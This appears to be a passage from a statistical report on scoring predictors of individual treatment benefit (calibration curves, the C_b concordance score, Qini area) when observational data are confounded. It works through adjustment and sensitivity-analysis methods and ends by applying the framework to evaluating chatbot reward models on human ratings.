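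Kou calls this a coarse check and says that motivation, health literacy or digital access could still confound the comparison. If motivated patients were more likely both to join and to control their blood pressure, the models would have learned the resulting bias, and their predictions would still have matched the test patients' results because those results had the same bias. The close match is therefore evidence against severe overfitting, but hardly any evidence against confounding.

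A randomised trial could expose a predictor like h4, because the observed benefits in the trial would be −0.13, −0.06, 0.10 and 0.25. *Assessing Estimate of CATE from Observational Data via an RCT Study* (Cui and Yang, 2026) proposes a formal test of this kind. The test divides a trial's patients into groups by their estimated propensity, then compares the trial's average effect in each group with the effects predicted by an estimate learned from observational data.

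### The error in C_b

C_b compares the average benefit, E[B], with the benefit from treating the patient with the greater prediction in each pair, E[B η(H)]. Confounding doesn't affect η, which depends only on how the predictor ranks patients. It adds E[bias(X)] to the first quantity and E[bias(X) η(H)] to the second, so

naive C_b = 1 − (E[B] + E[bias(X)]) / (E[B η(H)] + E[bias(X) η(H)]).

Subtracting the true C_b and putting both fractions over a common denominator gives the formula in Xia and colleagues:

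naive C_b − C_b = (E[B] E[bias(X) η(H)] − E[B η(H)] E[bias(X)]) / (E[B η(H)] × (E[B η(H)] + E[bias(X) η(H)])).

For the best predictor in the invented population, the calculation goes as follows.

| Type of patient | Share | η | Share × η × true benefit | Share × η × bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not obese, mild | 0.274 | 0.27 | −0.010 | 0.008 |
| Obese, mild | 0.183 | 0.73 | −0.008 | 0.017 |
| Not obese, severe | 0.261 | 1.18 | 0.030 | 0.018 |
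| Obese, severe | 0.281 | 1.72 | 0.122 | 0.031 |
| Total | | | 0.134 | 0.074 |

The average benefit is 0.050 and the average bias 0.087. The error is therefore

(0.050 × 0.074 − 0.134 × 0.087) / (0.134 × 0.208) = −0.285.

This agrees with the true C_b of 0.6298 and the naive C_b of 0.3446 that Xia and colleagues report. The true value exceeds 0.5 because the drug harms two of the four types on average. For h1 and h2, which rank patients identically, C_b falls from 0.6069 to 0.3307.

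So the confounding makes the drug look better than it is for every type of patient, but makes the predictor look much worse than it is at ranking them. Confounding that exaggerates a drug's effect can therefore lower the predictor's score.

Predictor h4 ranks the four types in the same order as the best predictor, so it has the same true C_b (0.6298) and the same naive C_b (0.3446). In the naive analysis, h4 appears perfectly calibrated even though it overestimates benefit, and its ranking appears mediocre even though no predictor based on X can rank the types better.

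The naive scores rank the four predictors correctly here, with h3 and h4 above h1 and h2, but this isn't guaranteed. h3 scores higher than h2 because it ranks non-obese patients with severe symptoms above obese patients with mild ones. The gap between the two groups' true benefits is 0.16, but the gap between their naive differences is only 0.09, because the bias is larger for the obese patients. If the bias for the obese patients had exceeded the bias for the non-obese patients by more than 0.16, the naive analysis would have reversed the order of the two groups and scored the best predictor below h2.

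### Which way C_b moves

A simple rule gives the direction of the error. Let K(benefit) be the benefit of following the predictor divided by the benefit of flipping a coin:

K(benefit) = E[B η(H)] / E[B].

Then C_b = 1 − 1/K(benefit), so a larger K means a larger C_b. Define the same ratio for the bias:

K(bias) = E[bias(X) η(H)] / E[bias(X)].

Suppose that the average bias is positive. K(bias) is above 1 if the bias falls mainly on patients with high predictions and below 1 if it falls mainly on patients with low ones. Dividing the naive E[B η(H)] by the naive E[B] gives

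K(naive) = w K(benefit) + (1 − w) K(bias), where w = E[B] / (E[B] + E[bias(X)]).

If the average benefit and the average bias are both positive, K(naive) is a weighted average of K(benefit) and K(bias), so it lies between them. Confounding then raises C_b only if K(bias) is greater than K(benefit), meaning the bias is more concentrated among patients with high predictions than the benefit is. The size of the bias affects how far C_b moves, but not the direction.

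In the invented population, K(benefit) is 2.7 and K(bias) is only 0.86, because the bias is largest for patients with mild symptoms, whom the predictor ranks lowest. The benefit has a weight of 0.364 and the bias has a weight of 0.636, so K(naive) = 0.364 × 2.7 + 0.636 × 0.86 = 1.53, and C_b has to fall.

If the bias is the same for everyone, K(bias) is exactly 1. Each pair of patients has one dose, so a patient's chance of getting it averages one half. η is twice that chance, so E[η(H)] = 1, and a constant bias adds the same amount to both parts of the ratio. K(benefit) is above 1 for any predictor that ranks better than chance, so a constant positive bias always lowers C_b. In the invented population, a constant bias of 0.087 would lower C_b from 0.63 to 0.38. Most of the fall to 0.34 therefore comes from the bias in the average benefit, and only a little comes from the bias being larger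 for some types than others.

Health economists use the same arithmetic to study inequality. In 2003, Wagstaff introduced a method that splits an index of inequality into contributions from several factors. *Decomposition analysis on the equity of health examination utilization* applies it to health check-ups in China. The ratio K minus 1 is an inequality index of this type, with patients ranked by predicted benefit.

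### Different biases, different errors

The trial of 800 patients in the previous section can be used to compare several patterns of bias. Its predictor returned 0 for a quarter of the patients, 0.15 for half and 0.30 for the remaining quarter, and the predictions were moderately calibrated. Suppose instead that doctors had chosen the treatment, and that the naive comparison had one of the following biases in the three groups.

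| Bias at predictions of 0, 0.15 and 0.30 | K(bias) | Naive C_b | Naive Qini area |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.27 | 0.028 |
| 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.028 |
| 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.019 |
| 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 | 1.13 | 0.20 | 0.038 |
| 0, 0, 0.10 | 1.75 | 0.30 | 0.038 |
| −0.10, −0.10, −0.10 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.028 |

K(benefit) is 1.375 here, and among the positive biases, only the one confined to the top group has a higher K. Xia and colleagues note that C_b can be too high when confounding adds more to the benefit of following the predictor than to the average benefit. This condition is necessary but not sufficient. With biases of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20, confounding adds 0.169 to the benefit of following the predictor and 0.15 to the average benefit, but C_b still falls from 0.27 to 0.20.

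The Qini area is half the difference between E[B η(H)] and E[B], so its error is half the difference between E[bias(X) η(H)] and E[bias(X)], and a constant bias cancels. A constant bias also cancels in the other rank-weighted average treatment effects because each is an average of individual benefits with weights that average zero, as *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects* (Yadlowsky, Shah and colleagues, 2021) shows.

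An uneven bias still distorts the Qini area, which is too large whenever the bias tends to rise with the prediction. C_b is too high only if the bias is more concentrated than the benefit. In the fourth row of the table, the Qini area rises by a third while C_b falls by a quarter, so two analysts using different scores on the same data could disagree about whether confounding made the predictor look better. In Xia and colleagues' population, the Qini area falls by only 15% (from 0.042 to 0.036), while C_b falls by 45%. The Qini area is therefore the safer score when an analyst suspects a fairly even bias and can't remove it.

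When confounding makes the treatment look worse than it is, the weight on K(bias) becomes negative and K(naive) no longer lies between the other two ratios. This kind of confounding is common in medicine, where doctors often treat the sickest patients first, as in the heart transplant example. In the last row of the table, a constant bias of −0.10 almost doubles C_b. A constant bias of −0.15 would make the average benefit appear to be zero and raise C_b to 1. With −0.20, C_b would be 9, which has no sensible interpretation. Sadatsafavi and colleagues chose C_b over a Gini index of benefit because the Gini index grows without limit as the average benefit approaches zero. C_b stays at or below 1 while the average benefit is positive, but a confounded average can be negative even when the true one is not.

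### When the confounder doesn't change the benefit

In the population with four types, better-off patients gain more from the drug than worse-off ones, but confounding can bias the scores even without this difference. Xia and colleagues show this with a second population, in which patients with the same X gain equally whatever their status. Obesity, symptom severity and status are independent in this population, and each is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

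The benefit is the larger of obesity and severity, max(X1, X2), whatever the patient's status. Status affects only who gets the drug and how well patients do in general. A patient with status Z gets the drug with probability Z, so average status is 2/3 among the treated and 1/3 among the untreated. Half the benefit is added to the outcome of a treated patient or subtracted from that of an untreated one, and the rest of the outcome is max(Z, X2) + 0.1 X1. Working out the averages for the two groups gives

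bias(X) = 1/3 − X2² + (2/3) X2³.

The bias is 1/3 when severity is 0 and falls to 0 when severity is 1, because status affects the outcome only if status is greater than severity.

The predictor is X1 + X2. It promises too much on average at every level, but the naive check disagrees at the lower end.

| Predicted benefit | True average benefit | Naive average benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.646 |
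| 1.0 | 0.750 | 0.917 |
| 1.5 | 0.875 | 0.938 |

Patients with a prediction of 0.5 gain less than predicted on average, but they appear to gain more in the clinic data. The naive curve is also flatter than the true one, because the bias is larger at low predictions. An analyst could mistake this flatness for overfitting and shrink the predictions more than they need.

Confounding raises the estimated average benefit from 2/3 to 5/6 and lowers C_b from 0.149 to 0.077. By the rule, C_b falls because K(bias) is 0.72, which is less than K(benefit), 1.175. K(bias) is low because high predictions tend to go to patients with severe symptoms, for whom the bias is small.

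### Is the error unpredictable?

Xia and colleagues conclude that the bias in these scores is often unpredictable, based partly on an experiment with one yes-or-no characteristic X (say, severe symptoms) and a yes-or-no confounder Z. The chance of improving is sigmoid(X + αZ) without the drug and sigmoid(0.1 + X + αZ) with it, and the chance of getting the drug is sigmoid(0.35 + βZ). Here α sets how strongly Z affects the outcome, and β sets how strongly Z affects treatment. To vary the strength of confounding, they varied α and β from −5 to 5, and they scored the best possible predictor for each combination.

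The errors in the calibration curve followed a fairly clear pattern. This is expected because the predictor gives the two types of patient different predictions, and the error at each prediction is bias(X) for that type. The errors in C_b were lopsided, and their pattern changed noticeably when the researchers changed how common each combination of X and Z was.

Three settings, calculated from their formulas, show how this happens. In mix A, 40% of patients have X = 1, and Z = 1 for 75% of those patients and 67% of the others. In mix B, 31% have X = 1, and Z = 1 for 97% of those patients and 28% of the others.

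| Setting | Average benefit, true and naive | K(benefit) | K(bias) | C_b, true and naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mix A, α = β = 2 | 0.012, 0.155 | 1.138 | 1.132 | 0.121, 0.117 |
| Mix A, α = β = −2 | 0.017, 0.197 | 1.059 | 1.017 | 0.056, 0.021 |
| Mix B, α = β = 2 | 0.016, 0.101 | 1.217 | 1.232 | 0.178, 0.187 |

In the first setting, confounding makes the drug's apparent effect more than twelve times as large. C_b barely changes, because the bias happens to be spread over the ranking in nearly the same way as the benefit. Reversing the signs of α and β produces a bias of similar size but cuts C_b by more than half. With the second mix, C_b rises slightly.

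The naive C_b can be close to the true value even when the naive effect has the wrong sign. In mix A with α = 2 and β = −2, the naive average benefit is −0.12, which wrongly suggests that the drug is harmful, and the naive benefit of following the predictor is −0.14. C_b depends on the ratio of these two numbers, so the minus signs cancel and the naive C_b is 0.13, close to the true 0.12.

The error in C_b is "unpredictable" in the sense that nobody can work it out from the strength of confounding alone, or from knowing that the naive effects are too high, but the word is too strong for the direction of the error, which follows a rule. A positive bias(X) always raises the calibration curve, as Xia and colleagues say. For C_b, the direction depends on where in the ranking the bias falls. If the average benefit and the average bias are both positive, K(naive) lies between K(benefit) and K(bias),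 so the naive C_b is too high exactly when K(bias) exceeds K(naive). An analyst who believes both averages are positive can calculate K(naive) from her data and judge whether K(bias) is higher, without knowing the true K(benefit). If the bias is even across patients, or larger for those with low predictions, the true C_b must be higher than the one she has calculated, provided that the predictor ranks better than chance.

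She needs outside knowledge about the bias, because K(bias) can't be calculated from the records without the confounder. Some of this knowledge is available in the Singapore study. Participants entered the data on the day they registered, while non-participants entered on a random date. Registration probably happened at a clinic visit, where a doctor might also have adjusted the participant's medication. The last clinic reading before entry was typically 38 days old for participants and 85 days old for the others. Kou says this mismatch could inflate the programme's apparent effect, particularly for people with high blood pressure or a recent diagnosis. The models rank these people highest, so the mismatch would make the Qini curves Kou used to compare the models look too good. It would also raise C_b if it favoured the top of the ranking more strongly than the real benefit does.

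Selection may also have biased the same study. Kou could include only people with a clinic reading in the following six months, and 51% of participants had one, compared with 35% of the sampled non-participants. Joining the programme makes a reading more likely, because participants get reminders and teleconsultations. Kou calls the direction of the resulting bias unknown, and the rule for C_b can't determine it without some idea of where the most affected patients fall in the ranking.

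## Can the true scores be recovered from non-randomised patient data?

The true scores can be recovered if the records include every confounder and doctors treat some but not all patients of each kind. The predictor can still use X alone, because the analyst needs the confounders only to validate it. For example, a researcher could collect patients' socioeconomic status for one validation study, and doctors who later use the predictor would not need to ask about it.

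Write τ(X, Z) for the average benefit among patients with the same obesity and symptoms (X) and the same status (Z). Under the assumptions set out below,

τ(X, Z) = m1(X, Z) − m0(X, Z),

where m1 is the average outcome of the treated patients with that X and Z, and m0 is the average outcome of the untreated ones. Both are averages of recorded outcomes. Xia and colleagues put τ in place of the unobserved benefit in both scores:

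E[B | H = h] = E[τ(X, Z) | H = h]

C_b = 1 − E[τ(X, Z)] / E[τ(X, Z) η(H)].

In their population with four types of patient, the calculation goes as follows.

| Type of patient | Benefit, better-off | Benefit, worse-off | Better-off, within type | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not obese, mild symptoms | 0.08 | −0.29 | 44% | −0.13 |
| Obese, mild symptoms | 0.24 | −0.13 | 19% | −0.06 |
| Not obese, severe symptoms | 0.22 | −0.15 | 67% | 0.10 |
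| Obese, severe symptoms | 0.38 | 0.01 | 64% | 0.25 |

The last column contains the true benefits, so the best predictor gets its true C_b of 0.63 instead of the naive 0.34. The adjustment works because it uses the share of better-off patients among all patients of a given type, rather than the separate shares among the treated and the untreated.

### What the analyst has to assume

Xia and colleagues list four assumptions. One is conditional exchangeability, which means that among patients with the same X and Z, the treatment they got is unrelated to their potential outcomes. If this assumption fails, some of bias(X) remains in both scores.

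Overlap requires the propensity e(X, Z) to be above 0 and below 1 for every combination of X and Z. Where it fails, a regression model will still return an estimate for the missing treated or untreated group, but that estimate is extrapolated from other kinds of patient. Recording more about patients makes hidden confounding less likely, which helps exchangeability, but it also makes overlap more likely to fail, because doctors may treat every patient who has some particular combination of characteristics.

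Consistency means that a treated patient's recorded outcome is her Y(1), and an untreated patient's is her Y(0). It becomes doubtful if "the drug" covers inhalers of several strengths. The scores then apply to the mixture of strengths these clinics used, and a predictor developed for one strength could look miscalibrated for that reason alone.

The last assumption is no interference, which means one patient's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome. This is reasonable for a bronchodilator but not for a vaccine. Vaccinated people protect their unvaccinated neighbours, so comparing the two groups can make the vaccine look less useful than it is.

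Z should also contain only characteristics fixed before treatment. If an analyst compared patients who had the same symptoms a month after the prescription, she would miss any benefit the drug had already given them.

### Three ways to adjust

An analyst can count the outcomes in each combination when there are four types and two levels of status, but with thirty characteristics most combinations will occur once or never, so she needs a model. The first table in this report is small enough to show how the methods work. Among better-off patients, 56 of 80 treated and 12 of 20 untreated patients improved. Among worse-off patients, 6 of 20 treated and 16 of 80 untreated patients improved. The naive difference between treated and untreated patients was 34 percentage points, while the true benefit was 10.

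Outcome regression fits a model of the outcome given treatment, X and Z, then predicts each patient's outcome with and without the drug. The difference between the two predictions estimates τ. In the example, a good model would predict 0.7 with the drug and 0.6 without it for better-off patients, and 0.3 and 0.2 for worse-off ones, so the difference would be 0.1 for everyone. If the model has the wrong form, its errors carry over into the scores.

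Inverse probability weighting models the doctors' choices instead. Let A be 1 for a treated patient and 0 for an untreated one. Each patient gets the score

A × Y / e(X, Z) − (1 − A) × Y / (1 − e(X, Z)).

Only 20% of worse-off patients got the drug, so each treated one counts as five. Each treated better-off patient counts as 1.25. For untreated patients, these weights are reversed. The weighted number of patients who improved is 56 × 1.25 + 6 × 5 = 100 out of 200 with the drug, and 12 × 5 + 16 × 1.25 = 80 out of 200 without it. The difference is again 10 percentage points.

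The scores are correct only on average, so a patient's score is not an estimate of her own benefit. For example, a worse-off patient who took the drug and improved has a score of 5, although nobody's benefit can exceed 1. The scores also become very noisy if some propensities are close to 0 or 1.

Doubly robust scores combine the two methods. They start from the outcome model's prediction and use the weights to correct its errors:

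Γ = m1 − m0 + A × (Y − m1) / e − (1 − A) × (Y − m0) / (1 − e).

Suppose the analyst's outcome model ignores status and predicts a 62% chance of improvement with the drug and 28% without it. Suppose also that a bad propensity model gives everyone a 50% chance of treatment.

| Outcome model | Propensity model | m1 − m0, average | Correction | Average of Γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
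| Wrong | Right | 0.34 | −0.24 | 0.10 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.34 | 0 | 0.34 |

If the outcome model is right, its errors average zero among patients with the same treatment, X and Z, so it doesn't matter how the analyst weights them. If only the propensities are right, the weighted errors average to the amount by which the outcome model is off. With enough data, the estimate is therefore correct if either model is. But an analyst who never recorded status can't include it in either model, so both are wrong, as in the last row.

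Flexible machine-learning models can overfit the patients they score. Cross-fitting prevents this by splitting the patients as in cross-validation.

### From patients' scores to calibration and C_b

Once every patient has a score Γ, the rest is averaging. For the calibration curve, the analyst plots the average Γ in each group (or bin) of similar predictions against the average prediction. For C_b, she ranks the n patients from the lowest prediction to the highest and calculates

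C_b = 1 − (sum of Γ) / (sum of Γ × η), where η = (2 × rank − 1) / n if there are no ties.

Among 1,000 patients, the lowest-ranked patient's score gets a weight of 0.001 and the highest-ranked patient's a weight of 1.999.

Yadlowsky and colleagues use the same scores for the Qini area and the other rank-weighted effects. They prove that the estimates are approximately normal in large samples if the product of the propensity and outcome models' errors shrinks faster than 1/√n, so each error can shrink fairly slowly. To get a confidence interval, the analyst recalculates the estimate on many random halves of the data. She could do the same for C_b, but the interval would be unreliable if E[B η(H)] might be close to zero, because C_b divides by it.

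Any good method of estimating τ can be used. *Bayesian additive regression trees for evaluating treatment benefit predictors using observational data* (2026) estimates τ by adding up many small decision trees, and uses C_b and the calibration curve as its two scores.

### One number for calibration error

A calibration curve can be hard to compare across predictors. Xu and Yadlowsky (2022), in *Calibration Error for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, summarise it by the average squared gap between true and predicted benefit:

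calibration error = E[(E[B | H] − H)²].

The obvious estimate replaces E[B | H] with the average Γ in each bin. This makes every predictor look worse than it is, because the bin averages contain chance errors, and squaring makes these errors add up instead of cancelling. Xu and Yadlowsky instead multiply two gaps for each patient: her own Γ minus H, and the average Γ of the other patients in her bin minus H. The chance errors in the two gaps are nearly independent, so they tend to cancel when the products are averaged over patients.

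They compared the estimates in simulated observational studies of 500 to 4,000 patients, with 1,000 repetitions of each. For a perfectly calibrated predictor, whose error should be 0, the obvious estimate averaged 0.223 with 500 patients and 0.053 with 4,000. The corrected estimate averaged −0.009 and −0.001. The worst predictor in the simulation had a true error of only about 0.039, according to their formula, so even with 4,000 patients the obvious estimate gave the perfectly calibrated predictor a higher error than that.

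The corrected estimates can still be noisy. With 500 patients, the standard error was about 0.07, too large to distinguish the perfect predictor from the worst one. When the propensity model was deliberately wrong, the weighted scores did worse but the doubly robust ones barely changed. With 400 irrelevant characteristics and 4,000 patients, the doubly robust estimate was too high by 0.010 on average, when the true error was itself only about 0.010. Xu and Yadlowsky nevertheless describe performance in this setting as roughly as good as with few characteristics.

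The confounding in these simulations was mild. A patient one standard deviation above average on the confounder had only 1.35 times the average patient's odds of treatment. The real data came from a randomised advertising trial, so they didn't test the adjustment for confounding. The study used 320,000 users to build two models and another 320,000 to test them. One model, a causal forest, had an estimated calibration error of 0, with an upper limit equivalent to a typical error of 0.0009 in the predicted effect. The average effect of the advertising was 0.0012, so even a trial of this size could not rule out typical errors three quarters as large as the average effect.

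Xu and Yadlowsky advise against testing whether a predictor is perfectly calibrated, because a small study will usually fail to reject perfect calibration even when the predictor is miscalibrated. They suggest choosing the largest tolerable error and testing the null hypothesis that the true error is at least that large, so that a small study makes the predictor less likely to pass.

### If a confounder is missing

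Now suppose that nobody recorded status. The simplest remedy is to guess the bias and subtract it. *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies* (2026) recommends this approach because readers can apply it to published results without the original data. In the population with four types, the naive average benefit is 0.137 and the naive E[B η(H)] for the best predictor is 0.208. If the bias is the same for everyone, an analyst would get these results:

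| Assumed bias | Average benefit | C_b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.137 | 0.34 |
| 0.05 | 0.087 | 0.45 |
| 0.087 | 0.050 | 0.59 |
| 0.12 | 0.017 | 0.81 |

The true average bias is 0.087, and guessing it correctly brings C_b to 0.59, close to the true 0.63. The remaining gap exists because the bias varies from person to person. But small changes in the guess have large effects, so the analyst needs some basis for choosing it.

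Sensitivity analyses with two parameters try to help an analyst who doesn't know how large the bias is, but who may have a view on how strongly a missing factor could affect treatment and the outcome. Xia and colleagues suggest using their α and β in this way. *Sense and Sensitivity Analysis* (Veitch and Zaveri, 2020) puts the parameters on scales that are easier to judge. Its α runs from 0 (the hidden confounder has no effect on treatment) to 1 (it determines treatment completely). Its other parameter is the share of the unexplained variation in the outcome that the confounder would explain.

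A sensitivity plot can show every combination of a hidden confounder's influence on treatment and on outcome that would produce a bias of a given size. The plot also marks the strength of each recorded characteristic, measured by how much worse the models predict without it. In a study of combined blood-pressure drugs, a bias of 2 would have accounted for the whole estimated effect. A hidden confounder as strong as age could have produced that bias, but no other recorded characteristic or group of characteristics was that influential. A doctor who thinks it implausible that another factor is as strong as age can conclude that the drugs probably work.

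Their plots concern the average effect, but the model also gives a bias for each type of patient. Their formula simplifies to

bias(X) = δ × α / (1 − α) × 1 / (g(X) × (1 − g(X))),

where g(X) is the propensity given the recorded characteristics and δ is the strength of the confounder's effect on the outcome. The bias is smallest for patients whom doctors treat half the time. When the analyst calculates K(bias), the ratio that decides which way C_b moves, α and δ cancel. She can then calculate it from the records alone. In the four-type population this gives K(bias) = 1.00. The true value is 0.86, because status affects treated and untreated patients differently and the model assumes it doesn't. But both values are below the naive K of 1.53, so the analyst would correctly conclude that positive confounding had lowered C_b.

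Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Long Story Short*, avoid assuming a particular form for the confounder. They prove that the bias in an average effect can't be larger than

√(R²(outcome) × R²(treatment) / (1 − R²(treatment))) × S.

R²(outcome) is the share of unexplained variation in the outcome that the confounder would explain, and R²(treatment) is a similar measure of how much the confounder would improve predictions of who gets treated. S can be calculated from the records. The result also covers weighted averages, so it applies to each bin of a calibration curve and to both parts of C_b. Older methods assume a limit on how much the confounder could change any one patient's odds of treatment, whereas Chernozhukov and colleagues make the weaker assumption of a limit on an average.

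However, the resulting range for the average benefit is wide. In the four-type population, status explains about 2% of the remaining variation in the outcome, R²(treatment) is 54%, and S is 0.94, so the largest possible bias is 0.16, nearly twice the actual bias. Even an analyst who guessed both strengths exactly could conclude only that the average benefit lies between −0.02 and 0.30. Since that range includes zero, she couldn't put a useful limit on C_b.

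### What wide bounds still rule out

Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, study predictions of an outcome that is missing for some people. For instance, a bank doesn't learn whether the applicants it rejects would have repaid a loan. The analyst sets a limit on how far the missing outcomes could differ, on average, from the observed outcomes of similar people. The method then gives the highest and lowest possible values of each performance measure, including calibration within a bin, mean squared error, and true and false positive rates.

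They applied it to personal loans at an Australian bank, where a credit score seemed more accurate for applicants with higher incomes. They calculated the "breakdown" level, the amount of hidden confounding at which this difference between income groups could disappear. Readers can then judge whether that much confounding is plausible.

Estimating benefit involves two missing outcomes, how treated patients would have fared without the drug and how untreated patients would have fared with it. Applying the same reasoning to both in the four-type population gives the results below. The breakdown level here is the percentage by which both missing improvement rates would have to differ from the observed ones, in the least favourable directions, before the true benefit could be zero.

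| Type of patient | Naive difference | Range with no assumptions | Breakdown level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not obese, mild symptoms | −0.02 | −0.52 to 0.48 | 3% |
| Obese, mild symptoms | 0.07 | −0.61 to 0.39 | 8% |
| Not obese, severe symptoms | 0.16 | −0.49 to 0.51 | 80% |
| Obese, severe symptoms | 0.32 | −0.36 to 0.64 | 78% |

With no assumptions, the range for a yes-or-no outcome is always exactly 1 wide and includes zero. Clinic records alone can therefore never prove that the drug helps any type of patient on average. They can still prove that some predictors are wrong, whatever the hidden confounding. Predictor h1 from the previous section is one of these. It predicts a benefit of 1 for obese patients with severe symptoms, whose average benefit can't exceed 0.64, and a benefit of 0.5 for the two middle types, whose combined average can't exceed 0.46.

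The breakdown levels also show which conclusions are robust to confounding. The apparent benefit for obese patients with mild symptoms could vanish if the missing rates differed by 8%. In fact, the drug harms these patients on average. An analyst who distrusts her C_b could still report that the benefit for patients with severe symptoms would remain under much stronger confounding.

### Survival times and repeated decisions

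So far each patient has had one treatment decision and one outcome, but many patients face a new decision at every visit, and the outcome is how long they live. If doctors start treatment when a patient gets worse, the patients who remain untreated for years are mostly those who stayed well. Scoring predictions of untreated risk on these patients alone is therefore misleading. *Prediction under interventions* (Keogh and van Geloven, 2023) calls this way of scoring the subset approach.

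One proposal is to follow each patient only while she keeps to a given treatment strategy, and to weight those who remain by the inverse of their probability of having kept to it. If the strategy is never to treat, a patient whose history gave her chances of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9 of staying untreated at three successive visits counts as 1 / (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 2.8 patients. The weighted group resembles the whole population as it would be if no one were treated, provided that the records include whatever influenced the doctors' treatment decisions at each visit. Calibration, the c-statistic and the other usual scores can then be calculated with these weights.

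In simulations where a model's predictions were correct, the weighted scores were accurate. The subset approach wrongly found miscalibration in the predictions for untreated patients and overstated how well the model ranked them. When the researchers deliberately violated each of the method's assumptions, the weighted scores were biased, but less than the subset scores in 58 of 64 comparisons.

Keogh and van Geloven also applied the method to 43,190 people waiting for a liver transplant in the United States. The outcome was death or removal from the list because of worsening health. The models predicted an average three-year risk of 54.1% without a transplant and 11.7% with one. The weighted c-statistic was 0.749 for the predictions without a transplant but only 0.561 for those with one, so the models were barely better than chance at ranking recipients by risk. They report that the subset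 approach would have given misleading estimates of the models' performance on these data too.

These scores apply to the two risks separately, not to the difference between them. To score benefit, an analyst could group patients by the predicted difference and, within each group, subtract the weighted risk under one strategy from the weighted risk under the other. For a single treatment decision, Yadlowsky and colleagues give a doubly robust score that allows for patients whose follow-up ends early, which can replace Γ in the calibration curve and C_b.

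## What plays the part of treatment when a reward model is scored?

Developers score a reward model by comparing its predictions with judgements that people have already given. The counterpart of treatment depends on how the developers collected those judgements. A chatbot can let a user rate a single response, ask her which of two is better, or just record what she does next, such as copying the text.

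| | One response rated | Two responses compared | Passive signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | A user with a prompt | A rater with a prompt | A prompt with the response shown |
| Treatment | Which response the user sees | Both responses, so nothing is left to assign between them | Which response the user sees, followed by her own decision to react |
| Outcome | The rating | Which response the rater prefers | Whether the user copies the text |
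| Possible confounder | Expertise, if it affects both the choice of chatbot and the strictness of ratings | The rater's interests, if they affect both the prompts and the preferences | The type of task, if it affects both satisfaction and copying |
| Missing quantity | The rating of the response not shown | Preferences between pairs that nobody compared | What silent users thought |

### One response, one rating

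Suppose a user asks a chatbot to explain a tax rule. The service runs two versions of the chatbot, one that writes short answers and one that writes long ones. She would give the long answer a thumbs-up (1) and the short one a thumbs-down (0), so her benefit from the long answer is

B = Y(long) − Y(short) = 1.

She sees only one of the answers, so B never appears in the records. The choice of response is a treatment in the strict sense. If the reward model predicts the chance of a thumbs-up for each response, the difference between two predictions is a benefit predictor:

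H = r(prompt, long answer) − r(prompt, short answer).

The formulas for calibration, C_b and their errors then apply unchanged, where X is the prompt and any recorded facts about the user. Confounding arises if users choose the version themselves. For example, accountants might prefer the long version and also rate more strictly. The service can prevent this by choosing the version with a coin flip.

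The lung patient had two options, but a language model can write many different responses to one prompt. An analyst therefore has to specify which two she is comparing, such as one from the current chatbot and one from its proposed replacement.

*Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency, 2024) avoids this choice by giving each reader a potential response to every possible text. The quantity of interest is g(x), the average response if everyone in the population read text x. Ordinary records show only the average response among people who chose to read x. In the paper's example, people who use hate speech are more likely to read hateful posts and to rate them highly, so a reward model trained on these ratings would overestimate how much the population likes such posts.

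Random assignment of texts to readers removes this problem. Lin and colleagues treat two datasets as randomised experiments. In one, paid annotators judged whether comments from the social media sites Reddit and Gab were hateful. In the other, people read a short text about the Hong Kong protests of 2019–2020 and rated from 0 to 100 how far the United States should support Hong Kong. The researchers who built the second dataset also randomised the content, drawing two or three of seven themes (such as bravery or mistreatment) and then a passage for each theme.

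The Hong Kong data can therefore show which features of a text people react to, but the hate speech data may not. Randomly assigning readers shows how people respond to a whole comment, but in naturally written comments, rudeness may go with particular topics or lengths. Random assignment also doesn't make the comments representative. The Reddit comments came from forums where hate speech is common, so an average over them isn't an average over ordinary posts.

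With random assignment, an analyst can estimate how people would respond to a new language model before anyone reads its output. She multiplies each recorded response by

P(new model writes the text) / P(the experiment shows the text)

and averages the results. Suppose an experiment shows each of two texts to half the readers, whose average ratings are 60 and 40, and a new model would write the first text 90% of the time. The weights are 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and the estimate is 0.5 × 1.8 × 60 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 40 = 58. This is inverse probability weighting with many treatments instead of two. It needs overlap only for texts that the new model might write.

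Even if what each user sees is chosen at random, most users never rate it. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) studied 372 users of a chat tool for programmers over nine weeks. They rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 conversation turns, or 0.6%. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analyses thumbs ratings of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, warns that the raters are self-selected and may be more likely to rate responses that were notably helpful or bad. It therefore advises against comparing rates in these data with rates in general traffic, but considers trends over time informative. Relying on those trends is reasonable only if people's rating habits stay much the same from month to month.

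Ratings of single responses can thus have both confounding and selection, as the Singapore blood-pressure study did, and a coin flip removes only the confounding.

### Two responses side by side

If the chatbot shows both tax answers and asks which is better, the user receives both treatments, like a patient who takes a drug one month and not the next. But the user can judge both answers within minutes, so a change in her circumstances is unlikely to affect the comparison. One answer can still affect how she judges the other, since an adequate answer may look poor beside an excellent one. Their order may matter too, although the service can randomize which one appears on the left.

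The label shows which response the rater prefers, so the analyst can compute the agreement G by comparing the label with the sign of the reward model's margin, without estimating any unseen outcome. Because the same rater judged both responses, differences between raters can't explain the preference in a given comparison.

The selection of prompts, pairs and raters for the test set is still not random. Razin and colleagues define accuracy on each prompt for a stated distribution of response pairs, then average over a stated set of prompts. For reinforcement learning, the relevant prompts are the training prompts, and the relevant pairs are outputs of the model being trained. For best-of-N sampling, the relevant prompts are those that users type after release. A reward model can therefore have a different true accuracy for each use, and a developer whose labels were collected with an older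 chatbot may not be measuring any of them.

### Passive signals

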